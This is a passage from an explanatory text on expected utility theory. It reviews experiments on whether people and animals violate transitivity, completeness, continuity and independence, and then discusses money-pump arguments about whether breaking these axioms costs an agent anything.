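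The theory also offered an explanation for why people often price one gamble higher but choose another. The woman in the example would price A above £4 and B below it, yet choose B over A. The same pattern could arise because pricing works differently from choosing, so Loomes and colleagues used only choices. They gave 200 people five sets of three options, put most sets on a single page, and let everyone go back and change their answers. At the end, they picked one choice at random and played it for real money.

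Of the 200, 98 cycled only in the direction that regret theory predicts and 19 only in the other direction. Eleven cycled in both directions, and 72 never cycled. The researchers argued that random mistakes would have produced the two kinds of cycle equally often.

That argument doesn't hold in general. In the example above, 42 of 100 people ranked C first, then B, then A, which was the most common consistent ranking. Someone with this ranking shows the predicted cycle if she mistakenly chooses A over C, but she has to make two mistakes to show the opposite cycle. If she makes mistakes in a third of her choices between A and C, and in a tenth of the others, she will show the predicted cycle 27 per cent of the time and the opposite one less than 1 per cent. In all ten sets, the most common ranking was one mistake away from the predicted cycle.

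Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that transitive preferences with random errors could account for the choices, but only if error rates sometimes exceeded 25 per cent. Asking people the same questions again is a better way to separate errors from preferences, because a person with cyclic preferences should repeat the cycle. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* estimated the error rate for each choice from how often people reversed it, and found that very few people repeated an intransitive pattern. The 98 people in the 1991 experiment are therefore weak evidence for regret theory, even though the count was lopsided.

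### Rankings that change

Tversky's students did repeat their choices, 20 times each, and the cycles were still there in the totals. But totals can mislead when a person's ranking changes between one occasion and the next. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the alumni centre (A), the library (B) and the coffee shop (C) come in this order:

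| Day | Nearest | Middle | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

The three days work like the car buyer's three criteria, so the academic picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her preferences are cyclic by Tversky's measure, although her ranking on any given day is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Here, the academic's rankings on different days take the place of the different voters' rankings.

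Shifting rankings can't explain every set of totals, however. Suppose someone picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. The two rankings must coincide at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever they do, a transitive person ranks A above C. So if she picks A over C only 70 per cent of the time, some of her rankings must have been intransitive, even though her majority choices form a tidy order. The general condition is the triangle inequality:

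*P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1*

The student whose choices seemed clearly cyclic does break this condition, but only slightly. The student picked a over d 45 per cent of the time and d over e 85 per cent of the time. A transitive person would therefore have picked a over e at least 30 per cent of the time, or six times in 20, but the student did so only three times. Across all the gambles, the student broke six triangle inequalities, but chance could easily have produced departures of this size (p = 0.34).

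When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to all eight of Tversky's students, only one student's choices departed significantly from what shifting transitive rankings allow. They also found four significant violations in 107 data sets from other experiments that pooled many people's answers, about as many as chance would produce.

They then ran their own version with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without any screening. It used Tversky's gambles with the payouts raised to 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles that all had the same average payout, and a third set with prizes such as sandwiches and cinema rentals. Each student made 818 choices. One student broke the triangle inequalities significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third.

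This is good evidence that strong, stable cycles are rare with Tversky's gambles, but it is a weaker defence of expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes an agent with one ranking, and someone who holds three rankings on different days needs three utility functions. Even if each ranking is transitive, we may still be unable to say what the person prefers.

### What the totals conceal

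Someone with intransitive preferences can also satisfy the triangle inequality. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, describes a person who answers the three questions once in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Her choices are cyclic in every round, yet her totals satisfy the triangle inequality and are almost identical to those of the academic with the three classrooms.

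We can tell these two people apart only by looking at which answers occurred together. Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that shows this, so nobody can check whether his students resembled the academic or Birnbaum's example.

Birnbaum's alternative assumes that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a round but sometimes slips, choosing the option she likes less by mistake. Researchers can estimate how often she slips by asking each question twice in a round. Someone who slips with probability e gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so if her answers differ 32 per cent of the time, her slip rate is 20 per cent. Researchers can then calculate how many cycles slips alone would produce and check whether the data contain more.

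This method and the triangle inequality can give opposite results on the same data. In an invented example with 200 rounds, Birnbaum's totals satisfy the inequality, but 71 rounds contain the same cycle. A model in which the person truly has those cyclic preferences in two-thirds of the rounds fits almost perfectly, and no transitive version fits nearly as well.

Birnbaum also criticises the triangle-inequality test for assuming that a person's answer to a question doesn't depend on how she answered it before. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that his own tests of that assumption have unknown error rates and give different results when repeated with the same person. Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming", so the dispute is more about method than about whether people's preferences are transitive.

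### Cycles that noise can't explain

The strongest evidence for real cycles comes from how long people take to choose. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) applied the method of the Zurich experiment on independence to two earlier experiments that had recorded response times. The method counts a preference as established only if, by every deadline, one option has been chosen at least as often as the other. In one experiment, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner.

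One participant in the scanner chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of trials. The same participant chose the $425 gamble over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent of trials, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60 per cent. The response times confirmed all three preferences, so the cycle counts as real. Another participant's choices looked just as cyclic (55, 80 and 60 per cent), but the response times did not confirm the last preference, and the researchers classed the case as inconclusive.

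The method also handles rankings that change from day to day. If the academic's ranking reflects how much she likes each place on a given day, each place has an average utility over the week. Averages are numbers, so ranking the places by average utility can't produce a cycle, even when ranking them by majority does. The response-time test is designed to find which option has the higher average.

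For half of the participants in the larger experiment, at least 20 per cent of the cycles that the method could check were real violations of transitivity. In the scanner experiment the figure was 9 per cent. The method could check only about a fifth of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and about half in the scanner experiment, because every preference in a cycle has to be established before the cycle counts. Both groups of experimenters also chose their gambles to study intransitivity, so the figures don't measure how often people's preferences form cycles in daily life.

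The conclusion depends on the assumption that quick choices reflect strong preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a lot of evidence for this assumption, which is weaker than those the earlier methods needed. But this method, like the Zurich experiment, can't distinguish a stable preference from a shortcut that someone uses every time, such as "take the bigger prize when the chances look alike".

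The cycles often run the opposite way from Tversky's. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a much better chance for a lot more money. Tversky's students chose more money when the gambles were similar and the better chance when they were far apart. Both groups tended to accept a series of small trade-offs but reject the large one they added up to.

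### The small-improvement test

Nearly all of these experiments made people pick one option or the other, so the recorded choices satisfy completeness whatever the person thinks. Forced choice also distorts the tests of transitivity, as Regenwetter and colleagues point out. Someone with no view about two gambles may pick each about half the time, and when the true proportions for all the pairs are near a half, the majority choices can easily form a cycle by chance.

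The small-improvement test, such as adding a free dictionary to the donor's reading lessons, is meant to tell a preferential gap from indifference. Some philosophers doubt that she must have a gap if the dictionary doesn't settle her choice. She may have a complete ranking but not know what it is, in which case a dictionary is too little to overcome her uncertainty. An experimenter who forces her to choose faces a similar problem. If she picks the reading lessons half the time without the dictionary and 51 per cent of the time with it, she could have either a gap or a complete ranking with a lot of noise in her choices, since both predict that a small improvement will make little difference.

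The test is more informative when people can decline to choose. The woman described earlier is unsure whether $50 is worth a 60 or an 80 per cent chance of $100. She always prefers a better chance of winning, so she can be indifferent between $50 and at most one chance of winning $100. If she declines to choose between $50 and a 65 per cent chance, and then between $50 and a 75 per cent chance, indifference can't explain both refusals.

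### Postponing, tossing a coin or declining to rank

In *Are Preferences Complete?* (2006), Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer had participants choose between lotteries and sums of money, but let them postpone the choice at a small cost. Someone who prefers one option should take it now, and someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay. By this standard, about two-thirds of the participants had incomplete preferences. But a person could also reasonably pay to wait because she expects to know her preferences better later, so the experiment can't distinguish incomplete preferences from a ranking she hasn't yet worked out.

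In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the same question three times in a row, and told them in advance that it would be repeated. Seventy-one per cent of the students switched answers at least once, almost always on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Forgetting and changes of mood can hardly explain these switches, because the answers were given seconds apart. When the students could pay a small fee to have a coin decide, 29 per cent did.

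These students may have lacked a preference between the lotteries, or they may have had a definite preference for mixing them. The parent who would rather toss a coin for the concert ticket than give it to either child has no gap in her preferences. She ranks the toss first, which violates independence. Paying for the coin fits this second reading better, because a person with a gap who satisfies independence doesn't strictly prefer the coin to both lotteries, and if she only wants to get the decision over with, she can pick one at random for free. The same behaviour therefore counts against completeness on the first reading and against independence on the second, and on either reading an expected utility maximiser would not pay the fee.

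In *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty* (2019), Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl had people choose repeatedly between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, with the option of leaving the choice to a random device. The known odds varied from one choice to the next, so a person with complete preferences should have been indifferent at most once. Roughly half of the participants used the device too often for indifference to explain it. But unknown odds also give people another reason to randomise, because tossing a coin between the bets makes the result depend less on those odds.

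In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked participants to rank monetary gambles and let them say when they could not rank a pair. The researchers estimated each participant's preferences from these answers and based payments on the estimates, which gave participants a reason to say so when they could not rank a pair. About 40 per cent reported this at least once, but they did so infrequently. Such reports were about as common when the probabilities were known as when participants had to judge them, which suggests that participants were less sure about what they wanted than about how likely each outcome was.

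When Nielsen and Rigotti forced people to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals. Counting these as evidence of incompleteness would raise the share of people with incomplete preferences to as much as 98 per cent. But noise also produces inconsistent choices, so the 40 per cent who said they couldn't rank a pair are better evidence than the 98 per cent figure.

Even a person who reports a gap in her preferences between two gambles may have declined to rank them only because working out her preference wasn't worth the effort for a few dollars. If so, gaps should become rarer as the stakes rise, and someone like the donor choosing between reading lessons and longer lives should find the decision easier than a choice between two small bets. It seems more likely that she would find it harder.

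## Do animals satisfy the axioms?

Most of the people in these experiments read about the odds, and many chose between imaginary sums of money. Animals can't read instructions and they choose between real rewards, so testing them can show whether violations of the axioms depend on language or hypothetical stakes. Animals will also repeat the same choice far more often than most people would tolerate.

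### Teaching an animal the odds

An animal has to learn what gambles offer before it can have preferences among them. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, spent several months teaching four rhesus macaques to read pictures on a screen. For two of the monkeys, each picture was a frame containing horizontal bars, and each bar stood for a possible amount of fruit juice. A higher bar meant more juice, and a wider bar meant a better chance of getting it. A bar across the full width of the frame, halfway up, meant 0.25 ml for certain. Two half-width bars, one at the top and one at the bottom, meant an even chance of 0.5 ml or nothing.

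The monkeys first saw one picture at a time and received whatever drink followed. They then chose between two pictures by moving a joystick or touching the screen, and received the resulting drink after every choice. Each monkey completed more than 10,000 training trials.

To find out when a monkey considers a gamble exactly as good as a sure amount, the experimenter offers the choice many times, varying the gamble's odds. The monkey picks the gamble more often as the odds improve. A curve fitted to these choices gives the indifference point, the probability of winning at which the monkey would pick the gamble half the time. Mazur (1988), in *Choice between small certain and large uncertain reinforcers*, instead estimated rats' indifference points by adjusting how long they had to wait for food.

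### Continuity in monkeys

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues used this method to test continuity directly. In a typical test, a monkey chose between a sure 0.25 ml and a gamble that paid either 0.5 ml or nothing. The researchers varied the chance of winning in steps of 10 percentage points. The proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses the same comparison to measure the utility of $50.

A monkey passed if it chose the gamble more often as the odds improved, going from significantly less than half the time to significantly more than half. All four monkeys passed with every set of rewards. When the sure amount rose from 0.25 to 0.35 ml, the monkeys needed a better chance of 0.5 ml to be indifferent, as expected. Two of the monkeys went on to harder tests in which the middle option was itself a gamble, and they passed those too.

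These results rule out a monkey that looks only at the biggest possible reward and uses probability to break ties, since it would take the gamble at any odds. They can't rule out every violation of continuity, because Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues could test only a finite number of probabilities. The worst outcome was also only a missed drink of juice, while people who reject continuity usually have death in mind. A monkey that trades one amount of juice against another might still refuse any risk to its life for more juice. Even so, the researchers noted that nobody had tested the axiom in people.

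The same experiment provides less evidence about the other axioms. The monkeys ranked sure amounts of juice transitively in all 141 sets of three that the researchers tried, but this is an easy test because they only had to prefer more juice to less. The monkeys could also decline to choose, and occasionally did when both rewards were poor. The researchers left those pairs out of later tests, so we can't tell from the results whether the monkeys had preferential gaps, which would violate completeness.

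The monkeys' preferences also drifted. One monkey's indifference points changed gradually over days and months. Within a single session, all four monkeys became slightly more willing to gamble, and their indifference points fell by between 2 and 10 percentage points on average. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that the juice the monkeys had already drunk was one of the causes.

### Independence in monkeys and rats

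In a second experiment, reported in *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave each of three macaques 18 common consequence problems and 18 common ratio problems. The possible rewards were always 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml, but the probabilities covered the whole probability triangle. Each problem came up about 6 to 18 times a session, depending on the monkey.

The researchers looked for reversals, in which a monkey chose the safer option most of the time in one pair and the riskier option most of the time in the other. They also looked for significant shifts in how often it chose the safer option, whether or not its more frequent choice changed.

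| Result | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Problems, all three monkeys | 54 | 54 |
| Outright reversals | 6 | 3 |
| Shifts in Allais's direction | 5 | 4 |
| Shifts in the reverse direction | 17 | 24 |

Outright reversals were rare, and one monkey made eight of the nine. Preferences shifted in almost half the problems, usually in the opposite direction from Allais's. The monkeys tended to gamble more when the alternative was certain than when it wasn't.

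A noisy expected utility maximiser can also show common ratio shifts, so these shifts don't prove that the monkeys violated independence. The common consequence shifts are better evidence, because noise of a constant size can't produce them.

Prospect theory's probability weighting fitted all three monkeys' choices better than expected utility did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also predicted a separate set of choices better for two of them. But the monkeys tended to underweight very small probabilities and overweight large ones, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in people.

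One monkey's fitted curve shows how this reverses Allais's effect. If 0.5 ml has a utility of 1, 0.25 ml has a utility of 0.323. A 30 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.372, so the monkey should choose a 30 per cent chance of 0.5 ml over a sure 0.25 ml. Dividing both probabilities by three leaves a 10 per cent chance of 0.5 ml, worth 0.090, and a one-in-three chance of 0.25 ml, worth 0.135, so the monkey should switch to the safer option.

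Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald found Allais-type violations in a 1985 experiment with rats choosing between food rewards, as they recall in *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves*. In *Animals' Choices over Uncertain Outcomes* (1991), MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio adapted the common ratio problem for rats and found the violations again. Like many people, the rats also broke the rule that a mixture of two gambles must rank between them.

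A rat that hasn't fully learned the odds could produce some of these results by mistake. The monkeys in the 2022 study had far more practice, with tens of thousands of trials over several months. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that this may be why the monkeys reversed their choices so rarely. Inexperience is a less likely explanation for the monkeys' remaining shifts.

The difference in direction between monkeys and people may partly reflect the problems chosen. Most human experiments use probabilities close to Allais's, in one corner of the triangle, and the monkeys' shifts depended on the probabilities. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues used the monkey data to predict the direction of the common consequence effect in 39 human experiments. Their predictions were right in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo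 and colleagues (2023) directly compared violations of independence in monkeys and people in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, and found that the two species made comparable risky choices.

### Bees, jays and worms

Transitivity is harder to satisfy when the options differ in more than one way. Bateson et al. (2002) cite two experiments in which animals had to weigh the size of a meal against the difficulty of reaching it. In one (Shafir 1994, *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*), bees chose between artificial flowers that varied in depth and amount of nectar. Some bees chose intransitively, while twelve chose as if each flower had a fixed value. Shafir suggested that some animals may compare options with each other instead of valuing each one separately.

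In the other experiment, Waite (2001) tested twelve wild gray jays in Ontario that were collecting food to store. Each jay chose between two wire-mesh tubes with raisins inside, and presumably felt less safe the further in it had to go. The three options were one raisin 28 cm inside a tube, two raisins 42 cm inside and three raisins 56 cm inside. Each jay chose 50 times between each pair of options.

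| Choice | Average share choosing fewer raisins |
|---|---|
| One raisin or two | 71% |
| Two raisins or three | 82% |
| One raisin or three | 48% |

Each of the twelve jays chose one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. By transitivity they should also have preferred one to three, but none showed a significant preference for the single raisin. A jay would choose this way if it stayed near the entrance unless going deeper offered a lot more food. The employer who ignores small differences in IQ scores makes the same kind of choice.

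Rankings that change from visit to visit can't easily explain these results. One jay chose two raisins over three all 50 times, and one over two 78 per cent of the time. If its ranking was transitive on every visit, it should have chosen one raisin over three at least that often, but it did so only 48 per cent of the time. The jay's mix of rankings might have changed between pairs, since each pair had its own block of 50 visits, but it would have had to change a lot.

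Even worms can violate transitivity by having cyclic preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the odour trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle did not arise from combining worms with different rankings. The researchers traced it to the way one odour changes a sensory neuron's response to another, so an animal can violate transitivity without reasoning at all.

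Other animals rank their options consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies' choices among several genetic lines of females formed a single transitive ranking, and that following it gave them more offspring. Consistency can depend on how much the animal wants the reward. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry. One monkey's choices formed several cycles when she was full.

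### When a cycle helps an animal survive

Biologists usually expect natural selection to favour choices that maximise fitness, roughly an animal's success in surviving and reproducing. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, argue that these choices can violate transitivity even though fitness is a single quantity. This can happen because the options available now may still be there later, and one of them can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

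Suppose a bird has two chances to find a meal before nightfall and will starve without one. It stops as soon as it has eaten. There are three places where it might feed, with these results per visit:

| Place | Finds a meal | Finds nothing | Killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Field | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Garden | 80% | 0% | 20% |

If only the hedge and the field are within reach, the bird should start in the field. Its chance of surviving is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65 per cent, compared with 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent if it starts in the hedge. If only the field and the garden are within reach, it should start in the garden, where its chance is 80 per cent, compared with 74 per cent if it starts in the field.

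If the bird can visit both the hedge and the garden, it should start in the hedge. The hedge is safe and offers a 20 per cent chance of a meal, and if the bird finds nothing there it can still go to the garden. Its chance of surviving is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if it goes to the garden first.

If we recorded only the bird's first visit, we would see it choose the field over the hedge, the garden over the field, and the hedge over the garden. Yet the bird maximises its chance of survival every time, and it satisfies all four axioms if we treat its options as plans for the whole day. Starting at the hedge is a better plan when the bird can fall back on the garden than when it can fall back on the field.

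Natural selection can also favour intransitive choices when some foods take longer to handle than others, as McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed in a 2014 paper described in the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*. An animal eating one item may miss a better one, so each item's value depends on what else might turn up.

An experiment can also create an apparent violation by changing the animal's state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that people can be told about the options, but animals have to experience them, and repeated experience of different sets of options can leave them in different states. A bird that has spent the morning with two poor feeders may be hungrier than one that has spent it with two good ones. If the two birds then choose differently, the difference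 in hunger could be the reason.

These arguments show that a cycle need not harm an animal, but they don't show that the bees or jays were maximising fitness. To test that, researchers would have to measure or control each animal's condition and what it could expect to find later. A cycle that persisted when neither changed would be much better evidence against transitivity.

### Do people and animals break the axioms for the same reasons?

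The rats and monkeys violated independence even though they received real rewards and nobody had described the gambles to them in words or numbers. Violations therefore do not require language, written arithmetic or hypothetical stakes, though any of these may affect how often people violate the axiom.

Similar violations in people and animals could have different causes. A monkey may misjudge the width of a bar or find it hard to combine several bars into one value, so Oprea's suggestion that people's choices reflect complexity could also apply to monkeys. An experimenter can't show a monkey the independence axiom and ask whether it wants to revise its choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people.

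The way an animal learns the odds may matter as much as its species. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people weighted probabilities in the usual way when told the odds, but showed the same S-shaped pattern as these monkeys when they learned the odds from experience. A fair comparison would have to teach people the gambles the way the monkeys learned them, by receiving one drink at a time.

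## Does breaking an axiom cost an agent anything?

The bird whose feeding choices formed a cycle lost nothing, because each first visit was part of the best plan for the day. An agent whose preferences among final outcomes form a cycle may be worse off. Philosophers who defend the axioms as standards of rationality argue that she will go through with a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together leave her with less than she could have kept. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something close to one for violations of continuity.

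Losing money to a dealer shows that someone's preferences are at fault only if she knew every offer in advance and ended up paying for something she could have kept for free. Anyone can lose to a dealer who knows more than they do, and if she ends up with something else, she may be happy with the exchange.

### Going round in a circle

Suppose the car buyer prefers a blue car to a red one, a green car to the blue one, and the red car to the green one, and would pay more than £100 for any of these swaps. She owns the red car. A dealer offers to swap it for the blue car, then the blue for the green, then the green for the red, charging £100 each time. If she considers only the trade in front of her, she accepts all three and ends up with her original car and £300 less.

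Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a buyer who knows all three offers in advance can stop the pump by reasoning backwards. Once she had the green car, she would swap it for the red one, so accepting the middle offer means ending up with the red car and £300 less. Refusing it means keeping the blue car, having paid only £100. She prefers blue to red, so she buys the blue car, which she likes better than her original one, and refuses the middle offer. If the dealer adds a fourth offer, of the blue car again, the same reasoning leads her to refuse the first offer.

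Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 with a money pump that works on a buyer who reasons backwards. It relied on the strong assumption that she would trust herself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed that assumption by having the dealer ask for his money first. He makes each of the offers below only if she has refused the previous one, and accepting any of them ends the dealings.

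| Offer | Terms | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the red car and pay £100 | Accept, because otherwise she will end up with the green car |
| 2 | Swap red for green, no fee | Accept, because otherwise she will end up with the blue car |
| 3 | Swap red for blue, no fee | Accept, because otherwise she will keep the red car |

She pays £100 for a car she could have kept by refusing three times. The dealer can raise the price by starting earlier. If he first offers her the red car for £400, then the green for £300, then the blue for £200, and then makes the three offers in the table, she pays the £400. Gustafsson describes a version that costs more than $1 million.

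The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that she could make it a rule to avoid any option that may lead to a result she would never pick from the full list. She would never pick the red car less £100 from a list that also contains the red car, so she would refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that she still expects to get the green car if she refuses, and she would rather pay. He also adds chance events to the pump so that both results she can expect are ones she would never pick from the full list. Her rule then gives her no reason to refuse.

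Real people do not let a dealer money-pump them for long, according to a 2016 study by Arkes and colleagues that Gustafsson cites. This doesn't justify cyclic preferences, because if people escape by changing their minds about the cars, their preferences are no longer cyclic.

The money pump works only if the agent has a strict preference at every step, but an agent can violate transitivity while being indifferent at some steps. A coffee drinker might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, yet prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson turns this pattern into a cycle of strict preferences by letting a chance event decide which cup she gets.

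| Ticket | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Y | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Z | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

Ticket X gives her a better cup than Y if event 1 occurs and an equally good one otherwise, so it seems she should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which lets the dealer pump her for money. She could avoid this by rejecting the rule that one ticket is better than another if it does at least as well in every event and better in one. If the three events are equally likely, every ticket gives her the same chance of each cup, so von Neumann and Morgenstern would treat the three tickets as the same lottery. But she would then have to be indifferent between X and Y while admitting that X can never turn out worse and may turn out better.

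### A gap between two options

Suppose the donor controls a grant that will pay for reading lessons unless she redirects it. She has a preferential gap between the lessons and the longer lives, so she prefers neither, and adding a fee of £10 or £20 to either option wouldn't change that. An official offers to redirect the grant to the longer lives for free, and then to switch it back to the lessons for £10. She doesn't prefer the lessons to the longer lives, so she may accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer the longer lives to the lessons less £10, so she may accept the second offer too. If she accepts both, the grant pays for the lessons, as it would have done anyway, and she has lost £10.

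Unlike the car buyer, she could refuse either offer without acting against her preferences, so she can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up free reading lessons, she won't pay £10 for them, so she stays with the longer lives. If she plans ahead and her strict preferences are transitive, she can follow this rule without ever choosing something she likes less than another option available at the time.

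Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent considers the plans that are still open and that her preferences allow. She may pick any of these that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never ends up with a result strictly worse than one she could have had, as long as her preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

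The proof covers both an agent who makes a new plan at every step and one who predicts her own later choices and works backwards. It also covers plans that depend on chance, but for the agent who makes new plans, the probability of an event must not depend on what she intends to do after it. Petersen shows that without the reference to earlier options, an agent who works backwards can still end up with something worse than she could have had.

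Gustafsson describes a money pump meant to force the donor to pay. The official again makes offers one at a time and stops as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | Terms | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading lessons, £10 fee | Accept, because refusing could lead to paying £20 for the same lessons |
| 2 | Reading lessons, £20 fee | Accept or refuse, because she has a gap between this and the longer lives |
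| 3 | Longer lives, no fee | Accept, because refusing could lead to paying £10 for the same result |
| 4 | Longer lives, £10 fee | Accept or refuse, because she has a gap between this and free lessons |

If she refuses all four offers, the grant pays for reading lessons and she keeps her money. Yet she pays £10 at the start as a precaution against what she might do later.

Under the donor's rule, she doesn't need to take any precautions. Once she has turned down the longer lives when they were free, she won't pay £10 for them at offer 4, and once she has turned down the lessons at £10, she won't pay £20 for them at offer 2. She can refuse offer 1 knowing that she will end up with one of the two results without paying anything.

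Gustafsson objects that the rule makes her choice depend on the past. When she reaches offer 4, the free longer lives are no longer available, and he regards the lost opportunity as a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film. He thinks only what she can still get should matter. If she has no preference between the free lessons and the longer lives for £10, he sees nothing irrational in taking the longer lives, whatever she turned down earlier. He concludes that she should take precautions even if she is certain she would stick to her rule.

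That last step is hard to accept, because if she knows she will never pay the £10, it is odd to insist that she pay another £10 to protect herself from it. Gustafsson may be right that breaking the rule at offer 4 wouldn't be irrational, but following it isn't irrational either, and an agent who follows it loses nothing. His money pump works only against donors who can't rely on themselves to break ties consistently.

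Another worry is that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the donor's preferences. Suppose she chose the longer lives over reading lessons with a free dictionary, and someone now offers her the lessons without the dictionary. The rule requires her to refuse, so she acts as if she preferred the longer lives to the lessons. After enough choices like this, she might behave exactly like someone with complete preferences.

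Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. If the donor knew all her options from the start, her later refusals only carry out a plan she picked freely. For options she didn't foresee, Petersen proves that the filling-in has a limit that depends on how many options she can't compare with one another, and that no filling-in occurs if no new options appear.

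A critic in the comments on Petersen's post replies that the rule just makes the agent fill in all the gaps in her preferences at the first step. This matters to Petersen because some researchers want to build AI systems with such gaps on purpose. But it doesn't make the agent vulnerable to a money pump again, because an agent whose gaps close as she goes along still never pays for what she could have had for free.

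### Making a plan and wanting to break it

The money pump for violations of independence works on someone who makes both majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem. He prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

Suppose he has a free ticket for a two-stage draw. He has a one-in-four chance of getting through the first stage, and the second stage gives him an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The organiser tells him that if he gets through, she will offer him $3,000 to skip the second stage. If he pays her $10 now, she will promise not to make the offer.

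Before the first stage, the agent wants to turn down the $3,000, because he prefers a 20 per cent overall chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent overall chance of $3,000. If he reaches the second stage, however, he must choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and he prefers the $3,000. Whether he takes it depends on how he plans.

| Way of planning | Before the draw | If he gets through | Overall result |
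|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores his later change of mind | Keeps his $10 | Takes the $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Foresees his later choice | Pays $10 | Has no offer to consider | 20% chance of $4,000, less $10 |
| Keeps to his plan | Keeps his $10 | Refuses the $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

The man who foresees his later choice pays $10 to avoid an offer he could have refused. The naive man pays nothing, but he gets a result he likes less than the one he planned for. He would also lose money to a different dealer. If he began with a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, he would pay $10 to exchange it for the two-stage ticket and, if he got through the first stage, another $10 to swap the second for $3,000. These trades would leave him with the same overall chance of $3,000 he began with, and he would have paid $10 or $20 for them.

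In 1988, Peter Hammond used decision trees of this kind to defend independence. He assumed that a rational agent should reach the same result by choosing step by step as by choosing once between all the available plans. Gustafsson makes only the weaker assumption that the man shouldn't pay for what he could have kept for free.

Mark Machina replied in 1989 that an agent who violates independence can still take into account the risks he has already run. When the man gets through the first stage, he has just survived a three-in-four chance of winning nothing. If he still counts that risk as part of his choice, he is in effect choosing between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and he sticks with the draw for $4,000.

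Machina gives the example of a mother in a similar position to the parent with the concert ticket. If Ann wins the toss, the parent doesn't toss again, although she preferred a toss to simply giving Ann the ticket. Machina explains this by arguing that the earlier chance still counts. Gustafsson thinks it counts only because winning a fair toss is a different outcome from being favoured. The man with the $3,000 can't easily make that argument, since his money would be worth just as much if he had never taken part in the first stage.

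Edward McClennen defended the man who keeps to his plan, an approach he called resolute choice in 1990. Gustafsson asks what happens when the resolute man reaches the second stage. If he still prefers the $3,000, he acts against his preference by refusing it. If making the plan has changed his preference, he has protected himself by giving up the preferences that violated independence. If the plan has made it impossible for him to take the $3,000, he isn't facing the original problem, in which he could take it.

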